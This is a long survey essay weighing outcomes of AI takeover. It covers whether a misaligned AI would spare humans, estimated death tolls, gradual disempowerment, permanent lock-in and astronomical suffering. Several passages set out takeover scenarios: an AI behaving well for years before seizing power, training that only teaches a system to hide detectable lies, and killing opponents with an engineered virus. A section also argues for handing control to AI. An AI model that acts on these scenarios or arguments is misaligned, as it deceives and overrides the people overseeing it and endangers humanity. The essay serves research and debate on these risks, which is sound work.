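Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. He doubts that this would save actual humans, because the AI might prefer an improved imitation. Similarly, he suggests, people trying to preserve nature might end up redesigning it to remove the suffering of wild animals. Christiano thinks ordinary kindness includes noticing when those you are trying to help hate what you are doing, and trying something else.

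An AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty. One commenter asks why training that left an AI slightly respectful of weaker beings would not also leave it with a slight taste for dominating them or watching them suffer. The commenter might rather be killed than find out. Christiano agrees that an AI could want things for humans that they would hate. He claims only that it probably would not be wholly indifferent to them.

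Trade could give even a selfish AI a reason to spare people, but Yudkowsky rejects the usual economic argument for this idea. That argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, each country needs 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours to make them and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and trades the surplus, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

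This result assumes that both countries continue to exist, but the stronger one could still gain more by taking the other's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work did not always cover the cost of their hay. Similarly, humans would have to offer a superintelligence something worth more to it than the sunlight and materials they used.

Other parties might reward the AI for sparing humans. It might one day meet aliens who value living humans. Some researchers also take seriously acausal trade, in which parties that can never communicate each act on a prediction of how the other would respond. For example, a civilisation that kept control of its own AI could simulate other AIs that falsely believe they have defeated their makers, and reward those that treat their makers well. An AI that suspected it was in such a simulation would have a reason to treat humans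 well.

Soares says that one version of this reasoning has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. He finds it more plausible that an AI would store scans of people's brains to sell to aliens, which might satisfy the buyers without keeping anyone alive. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that scans would also appeal to more buyers, since the AI could rebuild the people later. Greenblatt answers that keeping people physically alive would take few extra resources, and that buyers who cared about humans would probably care about what those humans wanted.

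### Killing people to win

These arguments about how much an AI would give up by sparing people apply most clearly to an AI that already has secure control. An AI still fighting for power might kill billions of people even if it would have been willing to spare them later.

Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days makes almost no long-run difference to the winners, but a faction that pauses that long to protect people might lose most of its future resources to a rival. A weak AI might also kill people to carry out a threat, or because it has no other way to keep them from stopping it. Soares expects less of this because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly enough to keep any conflict short.

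Greenblatt points out that human coups often kill few people and that a massacre can provoke stronger resistance. An AI that could gain power gradually might therefore have no reason to carry one out. His critics reply that coup leaders need a population to govern, whereas an AI with enough robots does not. If the AI were only slightly more capable than humanity, an engineered virus could remove its main opponents and make the rest of its plan far more predictable.

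The argument depends largely on how far ahead the AI is when it acts. Survivors would pose little threat to an overwhelmingly superior AI. Deaths during the takeover itself are more of a concern if AI pulls ahead only gradually.

### Estimates of the death toll

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, on average about 50% of people alive at the time would die, and humanity would have about a 25% chance of going extinct. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, but he shows how he reached his numbers.

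He starts with the damage from industrial growth. He gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight reason to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough. It might not be enough because the AI is unwilling to accept any delay, because rival AIs are racing each other, or because the AI never acts on such a minor priority. This leaves a chance of about 70% (0.85 × 0.80) that a slight reason exists and is enough. He then adjusts the figure upwards, partly because some AIs might have much stronger reasons to protect people and others might not want rapid growth.

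| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% die on average |
| A wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% die on average |

The three extinction risks add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points. The average of 50% therefore covers outcomes ranging from everyone dying to almost no one dying.

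The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. One commenter accepts the structure of the argument but puts that chance at 10–15% at most. Using 15% lowers the chance that a slight reason exists and is enough from about 70% to 12%. Industrial growth would then kill most people in the large majority of takeovers.

Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In 2023, commenting on Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance that nobody survives. He later cut the chance of more than 99% dying to about 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes, he became somewhat more pessimistic and raised the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. No data determine any of these figures, so the changes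 mostly reflect how hard the underlying questions are.

Christiano estimates about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people, which could still leave many survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another supplement to their book, they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, a warning that makes sense even if a doctor might conceivably save them. Soares was less emphatic in 2023, when he said he was not arguing with high confidence that humans would be denied a small future on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo.

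Greenblatt's reasons for expecting survivors are plausible enough to make near-certainty of extinction hard to justify, but they don't guarantee that anyone would survive. His 25% is also an upper limit on the probability of extinction in Greaves's sense over those 300 years, because intelligent and sentient AI systems might succeed humanity in some of the cases where every human dies.

### How secure would survival be?

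Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that an AI with a large enough advantage could protect humanity's future with little effort, including from dangers that humans might create. But it would have to be aligned enough to want humans to survive at all. He thinks training on human data might produce that much alignment. He compares it to the reluctance people would probably feel about letting an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out.

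An AI that is only just willing to give up the resources human survival requires offers little protection if circumstances change. If it would give up two billionths of its resources for humanity, it would spare us if that took one billionth, but not if it took three. An AI that spared humans for the sake of trade could lose that reason if it concluded that no buyers existed, or that stored scans would satisfy them.

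An AI that is kind to existing beings might also change its goals after long reflection. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, one commenter doubts that this kindness would last, because the AI might decide that other possible minds deserved its help more. Another replies that an AI with some kindness would foresee this danger and steer its own development to avoid an outcome it would now find horrifying.

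Greenblatt's estimates stop at 300 years, but a ranking of long-run futures has to cover much longer periods. If an AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of abandoning humanity each century, people would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years under its care. But the risk need not stay constant. The copying and checking that MacAskill describes as a way to lock in a constitution could also preserve a commitment to keep humans alive. Survival could then be extremely secure, but only if the AI chose to bind itself in this way, because the humans it protected couldn't force it to.

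## Is it a catastrophe if humans live on but no longer decide their future?

An AI that bound itself to keep humans alive could make their survival very secure and still leave them no say in anything else. People might keep their homes, schools and elections, and even grow richer, but be unable to change what the AI did with the rest of the world.

Sienicki and Sienicki would count losing control of the future as permanent disempowerment only if humanity had also lost every realistic way to regain its influence. Heavy dependence on AI doesn't meet that condition, nor does a ten-year loss of control. To keep their influence, people need the practical ability, usually through institutions, to set important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates, but they don't need to supervise every decision or understand every machine. A parliament could keep all its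 legal powers and still lose that practical ability if its members voted on laws that only their AI advisers understood.

### The argument without the deaths

Nesov complains in *Levels of Doom* that "doom" has two meanings, and as a result forecasters can seem to disagree when they expect the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both expect a 20% chance of extinction, a 70% chance of disempowerment and a 10% chance of a good future. One counts only extinction as doom and reports a 20% chance of it, while the other also counts disempowerment and reports 90%.

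The same confusion affects the reply to Yudkowsky that an AI might care about people just enough to keep them alive. Nesov says this reply doesn't address the concern of anyone who thinks disempowerment and extinction are similarly serious. An AI that cared slightly about humans might spare them but give them no control, so most of Yudkowsky's argument still supports a prediction of disempowerment.

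Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* makes a case for AI risk that doesn't depend on deaths. It has four premises. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity. Incentives and coordination failures will lead someone to build it. Aligning it looks like a hard technical problem, so some of it will probably be misaligned. Power over humanity would help with a wide range of misaligned goals, so such an AI would try to get it. Extinction appears only as an example of permanent disempowerment. The objection that it would take little to keep humans alive therefore doesn't challenge any of the premises.

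The moral part of the argument doesn't apply as easily to disempowerment. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, but many people already feel they have little power and are content with their lives. They may see little difference between disempowerment and a good future. Nesov therefore sees a reason to keep the campaign against extinction separate. If campaigners widen their warning to "existential risk", which includes disempowerment, they may lose listeners who expect AI to be in charge even if things go well.

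Nesov considers a future good, a "eutopia", if people can grow without a permanent limit, or stay as they are and keep reasonable resources. Those who grow might think faster, move their minds onto non-biological hardware, save copies of themselves or run several at once. They must direct this growth themselves, so compulsory upgrades designed by an AI would not qualify. A future could still qualify if growth were as hard as reaching the top of a profession is today, and if AI systems were at first far more capable than any human. Nesov expects some former humans who have grown powerful to help ensure that ordinary humans keep their share.

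### Sudden takeover

In the most familiar route to disempowerment, AI systems seize power before humans can stop them. Carlsmith (2022) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that this doesn't require any single system to take control. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them even though no one human rules the world, and many competing AI systems could leave humans in the same position.

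AI could also become very powerful without humans losing control. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes these two outcomes and asks what must be true for the first to lead to the second. According to Carlsmith, humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems both sought power in ways nobody intended and drove most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

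Humans would have chances to respond. Carlsmith thinks early failures in weaker systems might prompt recalls, new laws or international bans, and notes that several countries cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents. But a developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. People may also fail to deal with a danger they recognise. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem decades later.

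An AI takeover might look gradual until the end. A misaligned system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services, and behave well for years after its release. It might seize control only after another crisis had weakened human institutions. By then, people might depend on it too heavily to shut it down.

### Gradual loss of influence

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive catastrophes, caused by an abrupt, large-scale event, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a trigger brings it down. She imagines a world in 2040 full of convincing fake evidence and constant surveillance, where criminals attack power grids through hacked household devices and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but together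 they make each other worse, since a public that trusts nobody is hard to organise after an attack, and a failing economy leaves less money for repairs. Even a modest shock could then spread from one weakened system to the next.

Kasirzadeh contrasts slow decline with Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. A slow decline could still contain a decisive moment, the last point at which people could have reversed it, but they might not recognise it until much later.

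Kasirzadeh's accumulative path ends in collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow process that could instead leave a civilisation running better than ever, but no longer for the benefit of humans. No AI has to plan this or seek power. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, and AI could remove that need in three areas:

1. **The economy.** AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. Firms that keep human workers and managers lose business to firms that don't, so people lose their wages and then their part in economic decisions.
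2. **Culture.** AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their company. In the past, a culture that left people unable to work tended to weaken the society that adopted it. Once machines do the work, harmful ideas no longer carry that penalty.
3. **The state.** Officials rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and carry them out. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them, and it may come to see human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk.

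If humans lose influence over the economy, politics and culture, each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Voters could in principle tax AI companies and share out the money, but those companies would have great political influence, and AI-made culture would shape what the voters wanted.

The word "gradual" may also be misleading. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares it to a "slow takeoff" in AI progress, which could still take only a few years. The commentary also calls gradual disempowerment a "Phase 2" problem, which remains after humanity has solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse in Phase 1.

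David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks ordinary competition would push people to give up control even if their AI systems were well aligned. Rob Wiblin objected that if humans own all the AIs, they also receive the profits, but Duvenaud still expects a race to the bottom. For example, every factory owner might prefer to keep human managers, but an honest AI adviser would tell each of them that they will go bankrupt unless they automate. All the human managers would then lose their jobs, even though each adviser served its owner faithfully.

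Humans could begin to lose control of their future before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, considers teams of humans and AI assistants that outcompete people working without AI. If the teams' output reflects values that the humans would not have expressed on their own, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. The study does not treat deference to AI as harmful in itself. Someone who follows good medical advice from an AI hasn't necessarily lost control.

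### Would every human lose power?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that these pressures would disempower everyone. If human labour becomes worthless, income goes to the owners of the machines, who by default are human. AI systems could invest on the owners' behalf. If AIs earned wages, competition might push them down to the minimum needed to run the AIs, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. People with money would also decide which films and news AI systems produced. Davidson expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to gain enormous power while most people lose theirs. That would be very dangerous and might lead to a permanent human dictatorship, but some humans would still be in control.

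Kulveit replied to Davidson that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has little say over how much it collects or where the money goes. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them, and states may not keep serving the humans nominally in charge. If government AI systems are loyal to the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the systems are loyal to a president personally, they could turn a republic into a dictatorship.

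A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings gave up power peacefully with those examples in mind. The commenter added that brilliant writers who favoured reform also persuaded some aristocrats. AI-made culture might similarly persuade people to give up power, though groups that favoured human control could use AI to make equally engaging work.

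The monarchy example shows that a title can outlast the power that once came with it, but not that a whole ruling class would lose its power without noticing or fighting back. Davidson's objection is therefore strong against a scenario in which every human loses control, but it gives people who own no capital little reason to feel safe.

Growing wealth might also hide a loss of control. Suppose humans control 90% of the world's wealth, and AI-run organisations that answer to nobody control the other 10%. If human wealth grows by 5% a year and the rest by 10%, then after a century humans are about 130 times richer, but their share has fallen to about 8%:

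(0.9 × 1.05¹⁰⁰) ÷ (0.9 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 1.10¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.08

Davidson would question the starting point, since he sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own capital. But he constructs a version of the argument that he finds coherent. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival powers compete. The most profitable AI systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power, and they devote more than 99% of the resources they manage to things of no value to humans. People who object to these systems fall behind, and others adopt ideologies that excuse the systems. Countries can't agree to stop, because no country's AI can check another's without access to secret code and training data.

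Davidson still considers a disaster on this scale unlikely, because millions of AI researchers would have years to fix the remaining misalignment and a few powerful leaders with honest AI advisers should be able to coordinate. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans after people have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also suggests postponing work on the problem, since people will understand it better once it begins. Waiting is risky if gradual disempowerment takes only a few years, or if people lose the means to respond before they agree that anything is wrong.

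In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but overlook feedback that could slow or reverse the trend. People organise when technology threatens them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects AI to spread unevenly, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. The result could be open conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced.

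This makes a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment less plausible. But the machine-breakers had little lasting success, as Jedlička acknowledges, and a strike works only while employers need the strikers, so people would have to resist before AI could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments with AI-run security forces to be able to contain a revolt.

### The case for letting AI rule

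Some people think it would matter little if humans lost control to AI. An ordinary person is one of more than eight billion and has almost no influence over civilisation's direction. If AI systems took over from presidents and chief executives, most people's daily lives might hardly change.

People who have little influence individually have a great deal together. They can vote out a government, refuse to work or start a rebellion, and rulers must take that into account. Permanent disempowerment would take these options from everyone, including people not yet born. People also have considerable control over their own lives, which an AI might or might not let them keep. It could rule the galaxy and still let people choose their own jobs and partners, or leave governments in place while quietly steering every personal decision.

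Davidson makes a more ambitious case for AI rule, arguing that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI might be a grave mistake. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that an aligned AI might be better on every count, and that keeping humans in charge could then be like letting a ten-year-old make major decisions.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, accepts that such an AI might act in humanity's best interests but still regards the result as an existential loss. Krook compares it to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make good ones. People could decide for themselves and get worse results, or they could submit to the AI. The more they submitted, the more skill they would lose, until they could no longer manage without it.

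Krook argues that comfort could never make up for losing control of our future, citing slaveholders in the American South who claimed that the people they enslaved were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This is a good reason to distrust any ruler's account of how content its subjects are. The example tells us less about a truly benevolent AI, because the slaveholders were exploiting people and misrepresenting their suffering. If people under AI rule really were happy, Krook would need a separate argument that no benefit could compensate them for their loss of control. Someone who would accept less freedom in return for an end to disease and hunger may not be convinced.

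A more practical worry is that nobody could correct the AI's mistakes. It might try to help people live well but misunderstand what that involves, perhaps by valuing contentment so highly that it discouraged all difficult ambitions. Under a human government, people could complain and eventually change the policy. The comparison with a ten-year-old also supports only temporary rule, since parents give up their authority as their children grow. An AI could pass Nesov's test if it helped people become capable of sharing its decisions, but would fail if it treated them as children forever.

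Greaves's point about successors to an extinct humanity also applies to disempowerment. The future might lose much less value if the AI systems in power were conscious and flourishing, or at least partly shared human values. Carlsmith doubts that anything would be motivating simply because it was right, although some people expect intelligent beings to converge on the right goals. An AI built to lose at chess would not decide that it ought to win just because it became more intelligent.

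Carlsmith does not think humans have a "deep right" to power over the AI systems they build. Some of these systems may deserve moral concern and have just claims to political rights, and sharing power with them may be the right choice. He objects to humanity losing control by accident, before anyone can tell which systems deserve such concern or what the alternatives would mean. A worthy successor would also have little need to exclude humans, since leaving them room to grow and the means to do so might take only a tiny fraction of the resources an advanced civilisation could reach.

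### Three ways to lose or lend control

In one possible world, called comfortable custody, an AI takes control without permission. It gives everyone a long, healthy and entertaining life, but never lets them share in running the world or become more capable than they are now. In a second world, people ask AI systems to run the economy and government but keep the power to replace those systems or change their goals. In a third, people make a well-informed decision to hand over control permanently, on terms that the AI will keep.

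| Case | Consent | Can people reverse it? | Resources | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable custody | None | No | Enough for comfort, as long as the AI provides them | None |
| Revocable delegation | Yes, and people can withdraw it | Yes, if they can still manage without the AI or replace it | People decide | People decide |
| Chosen, irreversible delegation | Yes, from those who took part in the decision | No | Whatever the settlement guarantees | Whatever the settlement guarantees |

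Nesov, like Sienicki and Sienicki, counts comfortable custody as disempowerment, however pleasant it may be. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, uses a stricter test for calling such a world an existential catastrophe. It describes a misaligned AI that conserves humans as people conserve giant pandas, but it specifies that the AI also creates a future of almost no value. If the AI instead built a wonderful civilisation of its own, someone who judged the future only by its total value might call the outcome a success, while someone who cared about human self-government would still think humanity had suffered a terrible loss.

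People who let AI make nearly every decision aren't disempowered if they can take that power back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the rules. The difficulty is keeping that option usable in practice. A law might let people dismiss their AI government on a month's notice, but it would be useless if nobody else could run the electricity grid, or if the AI controlled all the information people used to judge it. People could prepare by training human staff, maintaining independent AI systems and regularly practising a change of control. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends reauthorisation clauses for major international agreements, so that the agreements lapse unless renewed. A similar clause could return power from AI to people unless they renewed the handover.

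The views differ most sharply on irreversible delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of disempowerment makes no exception for consent, although they accept that deciding whether a loss of agency ruins humanity's potential involves a value judgement. Krook thinks nothing could compensate people for the loss. Carlsmith objects to unintentional disempowerment, so his objection might not apply if people understood what they were choosing. Nesov would care most about the terms. A settlement that guaranteed resources and unlimited room to grow could pass his test, since people might eventually become as capable as the AI systems that governed them.

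Consent weakens over time. Suppose ten billion people unanimously decide to give up control of their future, the population stays the same size, and a new generation replaces the old one every century. Over a million years, the settlement would bind about a hundred trillion people, and only one in ten thousand of them would have agreed to it. Every constitution also binds people who never voted for it, but later generations can usually amend or overthrow it.

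People who are unsure have a strong reason to start with delegation they can revoke, because they can make it permanent later but can't undo a permanent handover. The exception is when delaying a permanent handover is itself dangerous. For example, rival powers on the brink of war might trust a peace agreement only if they gave an AI enough military power to enforce it and neither side could take that power back.

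## Which futures would be as bad as extinction, or worse?

A future with survivors can be as bad as extinction, or worse, because it contains very little of value, as after a permanent collapse, or because suffering outweighs everything good in it. An AI powerful enough to enforce a peace agreement forever could also enforce a tyrant's orders forever, and life under the tyrant might be worse than extinction.

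### Collapse and dictatorship

Suppose a population of a million lives at subsistence level for the next million years, with lives just worth living. On a view that adds up everyone's welfare, this future is better than extinction, but it achieves almost nothing compared with what an advanced civilisation could have done. If hunger and disease made most of those lives not worth living, this future would be worse than extinction.

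It is hard to see what would stop the survivors from rebuilding for so long. Even if they had only a 0.1% chance of rebuilding in each century, the chance that they had not rebuilt after a million years would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A collapse is therefore likely to be permanent only if something lasting, such as a ruined climate, prevents recovery, or if the survivors die out first.

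A dictatorship, by contrast, has rulers who work to prevent change. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts permanent global totalitarianism as an existential catastrophe, but notes that a stable dictatorship could have almost any value, depending on what the dictator wanted. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the people who win such power to be more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and says some might torture their enemies for entertainment. A dictator could later reflect and hand back power, but would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed.

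AI could produce such a ruler even in a democracy. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of the race to build superintelligence, an American victory would concentrate so much power that liberal democracy would probably not survive, even if humans kept control of the system.

A totalitarian state might not need a dictator. Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a state no longer dependent on its people might pursue only its own survival and power.

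### How a regime could become permanent

Past regimes have eventually changed or fallen, but MacAskill doesn't think this shows that future ones will. History could be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. New technology could remove much of what has brought regimes down, including death, disloyalty, mistakes and foreign rivals.

The AI-enforced constitution described earlier comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in*. MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. The method doesn't require one country to dominate the world, because two rival powers could make a treaty permanent if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

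A country could also use AI to make threats it could not take back. In an example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a country commits itself to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt its own people. It would be very dangerous for outsiders to overthrow a dictator who had done this.

Rulers might also never die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a biological ruler in power. Even a purely selfish ruler would have a reason to plan for the distant future, since they would live to enjoy it.

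The regime could design its subjects as well. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children. A dictator could then do without secret police, because the population would sincerely support the regime. Adults might also alter their own minds, for example to make their loyalty to a party permanent. Such a world is hard to rank against extinction. If its people are really happy, someone who counts only happiness could consider it far better, while someone who values freedom might consider their contentment part of the harm.

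Foreign rivals would matter less after civilisation spread to other stars, if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer. Whoever claimed or bought the most systems at the start could keep them indefinitely. The stars could be divided up surprisingly early. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A dictatorship could keep its share of the stars without conquering anyone, though free societies could keep theirs just as securely.

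A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. If a world government can secure its power for 10 years, it may use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 17 rounds, the government would have ruled for about 1.3 million years. But if each round carried a 5% risk of losing power, it would have only about a 42% chance of lasting that long (0.95¹⁷). To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the risk with each round, as a civilisation must do to reach existential security.

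### What could break a lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality does not keep values stable. Cities, companies and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change. Immortality doesn't give anyone power either, since we can easily imagine immortals competing with each other. Hanson thinks the takeover MacAskill fears would require one AI to get far ahead of everyone else very quickly, which he doubts will happen. Even a successful takeover might not last forever, because he expects the winner to face alien competitors in about a billion years.

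These examples are less persuasive when applied to a regime that can compare its AI systems with a stored original, which no city or company can do. Several powers could also lock in their own values without any of them taking over the world, if each were secure in its own territory.

Chance might also end a lock-in. Rational agents sometimes have reasons to act at random, so an AI dictator might one day take a random action that makes it lose power. Having copies of the AI vote on decisions offers some protection against random errors. If five copies vote on every major decision, and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a majority will go wrong only about once in 100,000 decisions.

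Voting would not help if all five copies made the same mistake. An AI that rules for millions of years has to keep learning, and new evidence might change how it understands its goals. For example, its constitution might require it to protect "persons", and people might then start uploading their minds. The stored original could confirm what the founders wrote, but perhaps not whether a thousand copies of one mind are one person or a thousand. After enough such rulings, the word might cover things the founders never imagined. A faulty argument could have a similar effect if it exploited a weakness that all the AI systems shared. The regime could ban any reasoning that might alter its values, but then it might never notice its errors.

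These objections make it unlikely that a regime would stay exactly as its founders intended. But it could drift for millions of years without becoming any kinder, and this would still count as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition if the drift stayed within a narrow range. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He doesn't predict that everything will become fixed.

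*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make dictatorships less secure. AI agents can cross borders and break the law, and secret police can't frighten them into confessing. Automation would also leave a growing number of citizens unemployed and angry. This is a good argument if AI systems remain hard to control, but the regimes MacAskill describes have AI systems that reliably follow instructions. And if a regime did lose control of its AI, power might pass to the AI rather than to the citizens.

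Attempts to prevent lock-in could also cause it. In his book, MacAskill suggests international limits on each country's population and a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to enforce such limits could itself lock in the world's values.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

People who work on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, complain that the term "existential risk" lumps such suffering together with extinction. Bostrom's definition covers both an empty world and one full of torment, though torment is far worse under many moral views. When people then discuss the future as a choice between extinction and utopia, they overlook how badly things could go for the survivors.

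Some s-risks are not existential risks. For example, a future could contain 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones. There would be more than a million billion miserable beings for every person alive today. But there would also be ten billion happy beings for each miserable one, so someone who adds up welfare might think that civilisation had done extremely well.

The suffering could happen without anyone wanting it. A misaligned AI might use conscious software as workers, or run detailed simulations of Earth's history, because this helped it achieve some other goal. Evolution, which has no goals, also produced vast suffering among wild animals. An AI without compassion might also threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from rivals who cared about it.

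Each of these routes may be unlikely, but if, for illustration, there were ten independent routes with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). An indifferent AI might also create happy minds by accident. Soares thinks a future close to the worst possible is very unlikely, but a future can be far less bad than that and still count as an s-risk.

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses a thought experiment to examine whether there is a limit to how bad the future could get. In "Common-sense Infernotopia", all the resources of the Solar System support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in agony. Someone can accept this future or take a gamble that will either end civilisation painlessly before the agony begins or create ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the gamble makes sense only when the chance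 of the larger hell is below 10%. That threshold seems plausible, although a utopia ten times as large may not seem nearly ten times better. Making a hell bigger always seems to make it much worse, so there is no obvious limit to how bad the future could get.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks goodness has a ceiling. Suppose a utopia in one solar system already comes close to that ceiling, while hells keep getting worse as they spread through roughly 10²² reachable star systems. Then the worst future is more than 10²² times as far below extinction as the best is above it, and even a 1 in 10²¹ chance of that worst future would make humanity's survival bad on average.

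One reply is that lives not worth living would be rare, because beings who would rather die could end their lives. *The case for being born* describes a similar argument against the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to bring people into existence. It adds that suicide more often results from momentary despair and is a tragedy for the person and those close to them, so it is a poor measure of whether a life was worth living. The reply also fails where suffering might be worst, because a farmed animal has no such choice, and neither would a mind that an AI created to carry out a threat.

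Most futures would contain both happiness and suffering, so their rank depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. In draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral views, MacAskill tentatively gives bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. At a weight of 4, a future is worse than extinction if it contains more than one unit of suffering for every four of happiness, and at a weight of 10, the threshold falls to one for every ten.

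In a hypothetical dictatorship, nine billion people have mildly pleasant lives, worth 1 unit each, and a billion prisoners have miserable lives, worth −5 each. If happiness and suffering count equally, the total is 9 − 5 = 4 billion, which is better than extinction, counted as 0. If suffering counts four times as much, the total is 9 − 20 = −11 billion, which is worse.

People disagree widely about such trade-offs. Some researchers who give priority to suffering have asked whether 40 years of happiness could make up for a week of torture, a ratio of about 2,000 to 1 in time. One critic would accept that trade and thinks the break-even point is between months and years of torture. Because torture is far more intense than ordinary happiness, these ratios of time are not directly comparable with MacAskill's weights.

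Human experience may also mislead us into thinking that suffering must be more intense than joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that an animal can lose its entire chance of reproducing within minutes but cannot gain nearly as much in that time, so evolution would have favored pain that is stronger than pleasure. Differently designed minds might feel joys as intense as the worst human pains.

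### Where extinction ranks on different moral views

On the total view, extinction is terrible if future lives would be good. Greaves and MacAskill have calculated that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸). *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) points out that this assumes the average life will be well worth living throughout humanity's future, although political and economic forecasts become unreliable within about ten years. Someone who knew nothing about the distant future might treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely and value that future at zero. Extinction would then be bad mainly because of the people it killed. But total ignorance is a strong assumption, since most people try to make life better for themselves and those they love, which is some reason to expect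 more good than bad.

The loss would also be smaller if another civilisation took humanity's place. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth if most other mammals survived. If no species did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that the region stayed empty. If the replacements were as good as humanity would have been, extinction would then lose about 75% less value than it first appears to.

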